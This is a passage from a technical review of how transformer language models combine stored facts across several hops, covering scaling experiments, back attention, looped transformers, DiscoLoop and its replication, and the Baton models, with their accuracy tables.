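Pretraining may supply identity bridges without anyone adding them, since ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at repeating names. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on single facts. When this corrected a two-hop answer, it usually also made that answer more probable in a prompt that omitted the first relation. They interpret this as a learned shortcut, but the model may have filled in the missing relation, as it may have in Biran and colleagues' deletion test.

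### The cost of each extra hop

Models need far more training questions to learn longer chains of facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on invented facts written as English sentences and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The larger of its two datasets has 500 entities and 20 relations. The table shows the smallest number of training questions, among the amounts tested, that gave more than 80 per cent accuracy on new questions.

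| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Needed after practice on shorter chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | – |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100,000 |

The number of training questions needed grew tenfold with each added hop, while the number of possible questions grew twentyfold. Scores could rise abruptly. With 1 million four-hop training questions the model scored 6.3 per cent, and with 2 million it scored 100 per cent.

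The number of possible combinations seems to matter more than the length of the chain. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the basic set of 20,000.

Teaching shorter chains first also helped (last column). The four-hop figure excludes 132,000 shorter questions used in earlier stages, but the total of 232,000 is still less than an eighth of 2 million. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped much less, and the model still needed 2 million four-hop questions.

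Longer chains need more layers as well. On the smaller dataset, the model needed three layers to exceed 90 per cent on two-hop questions, four layers for three hops and five for four. With only two layers, it scored 31 per cent on two-hop questions. The paper also proves a lower bound on the number of layers, L, for k hops:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per number, d is the size of the hidden state, and H is the number of attention heads. The proof assumes that the source entity doesn't affect the attention weights, and it holds for only some sets of relations. The formula is also far too weak to explain the experiments. For GPT-2 with 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.18 million, so the formula requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops.

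In a model trained on four-hop questions, linear probes found all the bridge entities at the last position but mostly failed at other positions. The researchers then replaced hidden states with ones from questions that differed in a single entity. Changing the first bridge entity had the largest effect at layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and changing later entities mattered at higher layers. The model therefore resolves the hops in order, but entirely at the last position, whereas Biran and colleagues place the first hop at the source position.

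### How far do small synthetic worlds explain pretrained models?

The strongest reason for caution is the amount of practice that grokking requires. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites earlier findings that it takes more than about 5.4 two-hop questions per fact, while 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of real questions, has about 0.5. To test its own method on real facts, the paper had to use an unusually dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people. The threshold may partly depend on how long researchers were willing to train, since Wang and colleagues found that the ratio of two-hop questions to facts affects how fast models learn.

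Ordinary text also gives models more practice at combining some kinds of facts than others. Writers often mention a well-known country indirectly, through a person or a product, and then state facts about it, but they do this less often with a year. This could help explain why Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that models succeeded much more often when the bridge entity was a country than when it was a year. But there are also fewer possible countries than years, and facts about countries are more familiar, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

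Some findings from pretrained models fit the synthetic account well. Shi's insertions of a country's hidden state worked only in fairly early layers, as expected if the lower part of the network holds most of the facts about that country. Other findings fit less well. Shi repaired most of Qwen2.5 7B's failures by rewriting only the first fact, without extra training on the second, so for most of these questions the model must already have been able to retrieve the second fact from a bridge entity in the right form.

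In the models tested, size alone did not remove the need to train on multi-hop questions. On the larger dataset, pretrained GPT-2 needed the same number of questions, 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. On the smaller one, the number needed grew just as steeply with more hops in models of up to 770 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards, though, and Gemini 3 Pro's results show that large-scale training can teach a model to combine many real facts.

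A more direct test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. Researchers could count how often each fact appears as a second hop in that data, then check whether the model combines facts that often appear this way more reliably than equally well-known facts that usually appear alone.

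## Can a changed architecture overcome the limit of depth?

A standard transformer needs a second copy of a fact in its upper layers to use it as a second hop. Researchers have tried to make one copy sufficient, either by feeding upper-layer states back into lower layers or by running the same layers several times. These designs can answer many questions that standard models get wrong. But some of these models find the bridge entity, have the second fact in layers that are about to run again, and still give the wrong answer.

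### Back attention

Attention in layer 6 can normally use only what layer 5 produced. Yu and colleagues add a second kind of attention, back attention, which can also use states from upper layers. It works as follows:

1. Run the prompt through all the layers and save the hidden states.
2. At one lower layer, compare the current states with the saved states from upper layers, and take a weighted average of the saved ones.
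3. Add the result to the lower layer's input, and run the model again from there.

The second step uses this formula:

B = softmax((S Wq)(T Wk)ᵀ / √d) T Wv Wo

Here S holds the lower-layer states, T holds the saved upper-layer states, and d is the length of the vectors that the formula compares. In ordinary attention, S and T come from the same layer. When researchers build back attention into an existing model, they need to train only the four new W matrices.

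In back-patching, the researcher chooses the layers, but this module learns during training which positions and layers to draw on. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained module mostly brought states from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" into layer 6 at the last position. These are about the layers whose features arrived too late in the logit-flow analysis, which is encouraging, though this is only one example.

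Yu and colleagues first tested the idea on small models trained from scratch to add numbers from 0 to 99. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8 per cent, a two-layer transformer 92.5 per cent, and one layer with back attention 93.8 per cent. The model with back attention had 56.7 per cent as many parameters as the two-layer model, but it ran its single layer twice, so it did a similar amount of computation. The comparison didn't include a one-layer model that ran twice without back attention, so the gain over the plain one-layer model could have come from the second pass alone.

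For pretrained models, they chose where to add back attention by testing the original Llama 7B on three-number sums. Adding it at layer 6 raised accuracy from 67.1 to 93.2 per cent, and the gain shrank steadily at higher layers. They then used layer 6 in four other models. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after adding back attention.

| Model | One-digit arithmetic | SVAMP | MultiArith | Two-hop facts | StrategyQA |
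|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 → 97.0% | 55.7 → 69.3% | 21.1 → 88.9% | 11.5 → 47.8% | 65.1 → 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 → 98.5% | 56.0 → 70.7% | 30.0 → 86.2% | 8.8 → 42.7% | 65.4 → 87.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.3 → 92.9% | 44.3 → 62.0% | 15.0 → 52.8% | 6.5 → 37.0% | 62.0 → 86.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9 → 87.4% | 63.0 → 71.7% | 26.1 → 47.2% | 8.8 → 40.1% | 71.5 → 87.8% |

SVAMP and MultiArith contain arithmetic word problems, and StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that draw on several facts. Only the two-hop column, which uses questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, directly tests whether a model can combine stored facts. Accuracy in that column at least quadrupled for every model.

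The "before" scores come from models that had no extra training. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the question type and answer format, especially where the starting score was very low. A fair control would train the same number of added parameters, for example with LoRA, on the same examples. Another would rerun the upper layers without back attention. Yu and colleagues ran neither, so the table shows that the full method raises scores but not how much the access to upper layers contributes.

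They estimate that back attention multiplies the computation per token by about 1.8. This matches a full pass through 32 layers plus a second pass through the 26 layers from layer 6 upward (58/32 = 1.81). Writing out a sentence of reasoning still takes more computation, since it requires one pass per token. An early version of the paper put the new parameters at 0.002 per cent of Llama 3 8B's total, or about 160,000. So few parameters could hardly store thousands of new facts, but they could be enough for a model to learn how to phrase its answers.

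### Running the same layers twice

Layer sharing is a simpler way to remove the need for a second copy of each fact. Wang and colleagues tested it in an eight-layer model whose upper four layers had the same weights as the lower four. Anything the lower half learned about Lennon's spouse was therefore available in the upper half, which explains why the model could eventually combine isolated facts. Zhang and Chen (2026) note in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that the model had 12.6 two-hop training questions per fact.

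A looped transformer extends this idea to any number of passes. If f is a block of layers and H(k) is the set of hidden states after k passes, then:

H(k + 1) = f(H(k))

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested a four-layer block on a network of facts the same size as Wang and colleagues', with the same share of isolated facts. With one pass through the block, the model never learned to combine isolated facts. With two passes it began to succeed, and with four it learned in about 2,000 rounds of training instead of 7,000. Training with four passes also took fewer hours, even though each round required more computation.

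A standard eight-layer transformer does as much computation as four layers run twice and has more parameters, but it scored zero on pairs of isolated facts however long it was trained. The logit lens could still decode the bridge entity, even for questions the model failed. The model had enough layers and had completed the first hop, but its later layers didn't contain the second fact.

Early in training, the looped model answered its training questions although the lens could not reliably decode the bridge entity, which suggests it had memorised the answers. The bridge entity then became decodable, and the model began to combine practised facts in new pairs. It succeeded with isolated facts only much later, at around 10,000 rounds of training, compared with about 100 to memorise the training set.

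Extra passes also helped with longer chains. Kohli and colleagues trained looped models on a smaller network, adding one hop each time the model mastered the current length. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 hops. With more passes at test time, it could answer questions of up to 24 hops. Part of that range came from seeing longer chains in training, so the researchers also trained several models on the same data, with chains of up to 12 hops. The model trained with six passes reached 14 hops, and the one trained with eight reached 19.

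A model whose number of passes varied during training needed more than 1.3 million steps to master four-hop questions, but few more to progress from four hops to 19. This fits the idea that the hard part is learning a reusable lookup. However, the questions used only practised facts, so they test whether the model can handle longer chains, not whether it can use isolated facts.

The right answer's lead over the next-best answer grew with each pass up to a point, then shrank, which Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The lead was smaller for longer chains. They reduced wasted passes by halting the model when its output had nearly stopped changing and it was also confident. Using the first condition alone often halted the model too soon.

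### A bridge entity that the next pass can't use

In Kohli and colleagues' network, isolated facts involved the same entities as practised ones. A question might require an isolated fact about Lennon, but training would almost certainly have used Lennon as a bridge between other facts. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *DiscoLoop*, using two separate networks of 500 entities each. The model learned 5,000 single facts about each network but practised two-hop questions only on the first, so no entity in the second had served as a bridge.

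A looped transformer trained to run its layers twice answered all its training questions, 71.1 per cent of new questions about the first network, and only 8.3 per cent about the second. One pass was enough to recall each individual fact, and the second pass used the same weights, so storage doesn't explain these failures. The model had also found the bridge entity. After the first pass, the logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of almost exactly 1 in both networks.

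The problem was that the bridge reached the second pass in an unfamiliar form. The model had learned facts about "Lennon" from prompts in which his name enters the network as an embedding. In a two-hop question, the second pass instead received the hidden state used to predict "Lennon" as output. The cosine similarity between this state and the embedding, which would be 1 if they pointed in the same direction, averaged 0.33 in the first network and 0.27 in the second.

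To test this explanation, Fu and colleagues left the weights alone and mixed the embedding into the hidden state between the two passes:

h ← (1 − α) h + α norm(W[b])

Here b is the word that the logit lens ranks highest, and W[b] is its embedding. Accuracy on the second network rose from 8.3 to 25.9 per cent with α at 0.1, and accuracy on both networks approached 100 per cent with α around 0.5. Because b came from the model itself, the intervention only changed the form of a result that the model had already computed, without adding information about the right answer.

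This is stronger evidence than a successful back-patch, because Fu and colleagues applied the same change to every question instead of searching for a layer pair that worked on each one. It also agrees with Shi's finding that the form of the bridge entity matters in pretrained models.

Their new architecture, DiscoLoop, builds this correction into the model. After each pass except the last, it converts every hidden state into probabilities for the next token, averages the tokens' embeddings according to those probabilities, and adds the result to the state:

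h ← h + α norm(Σ p(v) W[v])

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the model assigns all the probability to "Lennon", the sum is that token's embedding. If it splits the probability between two singers, the next pass receives a blend of their embeddings. The procedure resembles writing an intermediate answer and reading it back, except that the model never picks a single word and the text doesn't grow.

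Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy for DiscoLoop on both networks. A standard transformer with the same amount of computation scored below 20 per cent on the first network and about zero on the second. They also wrote the facts as English sentences and tested two word orders, "Finley's teacher's wife is" and "Who is the wife of the teacher of Finley?" DiscoLoop correctly answered nearly all new questions about the first network and roughly 95 per cent of those about the second. The plain looped model reached about 90 per cent on the first network but failed on the second, especially with the longer wording.

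### Gains on general benchmarks

Ordinary benchmarks show smaller effects and don't isolate the ability to combine facts. Kohli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Saunshi and colleagues (2025), who trained looped models on 250 billion tokens of general text. Compared with standard models of the same effective depth, the looped models tended to reason better but were worse at memorising facts and predicting text. Weaker memorisation is a problem for multi-hop questions because a model can't combine facts it hasn't stored. As a compromise, Saunshi and colleagues also proposed a training penalty that makes certain layers more alike without forcing them to be identical.

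Fu and colleagues tested DiscoLoop on the design of Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025. They trained three models with 440 million parameters on 20 billion tokens, each running its layers four times. DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 per cent over seven benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for plain looping and 49.8 for PonderLM, which passes on only the averaged embeddings. Each result comes from a single training run, and the benchmarks cover commonsense, science and reading questions. The 1.2-point gain over plain looping may be useful, but it provides little evidence on whether the models combine stored facts.

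### Models that copy their first answer

Zhang and Chen tried to reproduce the DiscoLoop result in November 2026, using the same two-network task. They trained the model 32 times with various settings, and it never exceeded about 2 per cent accuracy on questions about the second network. Fu and colleagues' paper omits the model's size and some training settings, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. But Zhang and Chen found how their own versions failed.

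DiscoLoop feeds back the decoded prediction at every position, including the last. If the first pass already produces an answer there, the second pass can copy it. In these runs, the first pass alone eventually answered 98 to 100 per cent of the two-hop training questions, so the model had memorised them. When Zhang and Chen replaced the fed-back answer with another entity, the model's final answer changed to that entity for every test question. Replacing the fed-back bridge entity almost never produced the answer that matched the new bridge.

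They then removed the feedback at the last position and kept it everywhere else. Two runs reached 97 and 100 per cent on the second network. Replacing the bridge entity now produced the matching answer for 94 and 99 per cent of questions, so these models did use the bridge. Fu and colleagues' central finding about embeddings therefore held up despite the failed replication, but the claim that DiscoLoop reliably learns to take advantage of it did not.

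The models in Zhang and Chen's main comparison were a standard eight-layer transformer, a four-layer block run twice, and DiscoLoop. They trained each in two ways, either to predict only the answer or to predict every token as ordinary language models do. None ever exceeded 1.2 per cent on the second network. Zhang and Chen attribute this to three different faults:

- The standard model has no copy of the second fact in its upper layers.
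- The plain looped model passes on the bridge entity as a hidden state instead of an embedding.
- DiscoLoop can copy the answer from its first pass.

More practice might fix the fault in the plain looped model. Zhang and Chen gave the models two practice questions per fact, while Kohli and colleagues' looped model succeeded with about seven. With four questions per fact, the accuracy of the looped model trained only on answers rose to 100 per cent on the first network but stayed below 8 per cent on the second. Kohli and colleagues' model may instead have succeeded because nearly all its bridge entities had served as bridges before.

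### How the Baton models pass on the bridge entity

Zhang and Chen designed a family of looped models, called Baton, to avoid all three faults. Each position has an extra slot that later positions can attend to. During the first pass, the slot holds the embedding of that position's word. Between the passes, the model replaces that embedding with the embedding of the entity it has just predicted, so the entity's name is available in the second pass almost as if it had been in the prompt.

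The best version, Baton-Q₀, gets that prediction from an extra state at each position. This state takes the word "is" as its input, whatever the actual word, and reads only what comes before. For "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the model works like this:

1. At the second "'s", the extra state processes the text as if it read "Imagine's performer is". This is an ordinary one-hop question, so the state predicts "John Lennon".
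2. The model writes Lennon's embedding into the slot at that position.
3. In the second pass, the last position reads "Lennon" from the slot and "spouse" from the prompt, and the same layers that answer one-hop questions produce "Yoko Ono".

The last position can read only the slots of earlier positions, so it can't copy an answer from its own first pass. The table shows average accuracy on the second network for three versions.

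| Model | Trained to predict | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | Answer only | 100% | 99% |
| Baton-H | Every token | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | Answer only | 85% | 29% |
| Baton-Q | Every token | 69% | 12% |
| Baton-Q₀ | Answer only | 99% | 99% |
| Baton-Q₀ | Every token | 78% | 49% |

Baton-H has no extra state and fills the slot from the ordinary state. This works when the model trains only on answers. When it trains on every token, the state at the second "'s" has to predict the next word, "spouse", so it no longer predicts "Lennon". Baton-Q places its extra states one position earlier, which lets the last position copy the answers to one-hop questions. The layers then get less training in looking up facts about the second network, and two-hop accuracy falls.

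Zhang and Chen also predicted what would happen if Baton-Q₀ wrote the extra state into the slot without first turning it into an embedding. Accuracy on the second network was at most about 3 per cent, even though the extra state still predicted the correct bridge for at least 99.9 per cent of those questions. On the first network, the changed model scored 92 to 94 per cent when it trained only on answers. The model could therefore learn to read hidden states for entities it had practised with, but it couldn't apply that skill to the others.

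### Why Baton's accuracy rises and then falls

Baton-Q₀ keeps its accuracy when it trains only on answers, but loses much of it when it trains on every token. Zhang and Chen looked for the cause in words that the preceding text doesn't determine. After "Imagine's performer's", a sentence might continue with "spouse", "birthplace" or any of eight other relations. For each description, the training set contains only about two of these ten relations, chosen at random.

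The signal that corrects the model's prediction for one word can be split into three parts:

q − y = (q − r) + (r − p) + (p − y)

q is the model's set of probabilities, and y is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for the rest. p is the set of frequencies in the training data, and r is the best prediction that can be made from the relevant facts while treating all entities alike. The term p − y is noise from the particular example, r − p rewards memorising which relations happened to follow which description, and q − r remains even without the other two terms.

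Replacing each actual word with the training frequencies removed the noise and raised average final accuracy over six runs from 49 to 73 per cent. Replacing each word with r also removed the reward for memorising, but final accuracy was only 58 per cent. Neither change prevented the decline, so noise and memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Changes to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, didn't prevent it either.

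The failure arises in the second hop. At the end of training, in 17 of the 18 runs trained on every token, the model wrote the correct bridge entity into the slot for 86 to 100 per cent of the questions. It also answered every question about a single fact from the second network. Inserting the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. Most of the loss had occurred before the last MLP of the second pass.

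Having to predict the second relation seems to cause much of the harm. When the targets were r, leaving out that prediction kept final accuracy at 99 per cent. With ordinary targets, leaving it out raised peak accuracy from 78 to 96 per cent, but accuracy still fell to 61 per cent by the end, so predicting other words must also do some damage. Zhang and Chen don't know how these predictions alter the second hop.

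The training data contains no two-hop questions about the second network, so training would not correct the change once it began. The model can lose its ability to answer these questions without making more mistakes on its training examples. Its accuracy on the first network stays near 100 per cent throughout.

It is unclear whether large language models show the same decline. The Baton models have about 3.4 million parameters, every name is a single token, and all sentences follow one template. Inserting "is" works because every answer in this language follows that word. Ordinary text has no such fixed marker, but it contains many sentences that mention an entity indirectly and then say something about it. Predicting sentences of this kind did the most harm here.

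### Two hops through facts in the prompt

Models can fail even when the prompt states both facts, so early storage is not the only problem. In the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models*, even the best models did only somewhat better than guessing, although the whole prompt was only about 100 tokens long.

The test was part of a comparison of 64 models, all trained from scratch. Besides standard transformers, it covered three designs (Mamba2, GLA5 and GDN2) that compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size instead of attending to every earlier token. It also tested each design with Canon layers, which give every position a direct, weighted mix of its own state and those of the three positions before it:

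h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t−1) + w₂h(t−2) + w₃h(t−3)

Each w is a list of learned weights, one for every number in the state. Canon layers improved the transformers' scores on standard benchmarks at every size. At 8 billion parameters, transformers with Canon layers needed about 30 per cent fewer training tokens to reach a given score on MMLU. But with or without Canon layers, every model except the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored within five points of guessing on the two-hop test.

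With no background text, all the designs could find a single stated fact, answering the one-hop version correctly at least 99.1 per cent of the time. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers still scored at least 99.5 per cent, while the designs with fixed-size memories fell to between 72 and 98 per cent. The two-hop failure was therefore present even without distracting text to make the facts harder to find.

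These results show that a 32-layer transformer may fail to make two lookups in a row even when it has ample depth and both facts are in its context. They can't show whether a model stores a fact in the wrong layer, because the models didn't have to recall any facts. *Physics of Language Models* recommends including simple reasoning examples from early in pretraining, and cites earlier experiments in which a small transformer with Canon layers quickly learned multi-hop retrieval from such examples. In Greenblatt's results, Claude Opus 4.5 followed most four-hop chains through tables in its prompt, which also suggests that training can overcome the failure to chain lookups.

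### Is depth the bottleneck?

The number of layers alone does not set the limit on two-hop questions. Kohli and colleagues' standard and looped models both ran eight layers, but only the looped one learned to combine isolated facts. Fu and colleagues raised accuracy from 8.3 to almost 100 per cent without adding a layer or a pass, by changing only the form in which the bridge entity entered the second pass. In both experiments, the logit lens could decode the bridge entity in models that went on to fail.

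Depth matters for longer chains, since each lookup takes at least some layers and Kohli and colleagues' models needed more passes to follow more hops. But the next fact must also be available in layers the model has yet to run, and the bridge entity must be in a form those layers can use. Looping meets the first requirement by design. The second depends on how the model passes on its intermediate result and on what its training rewards. Baton's decline shows that a model can learn to meet this requirement and later stop meeting it.
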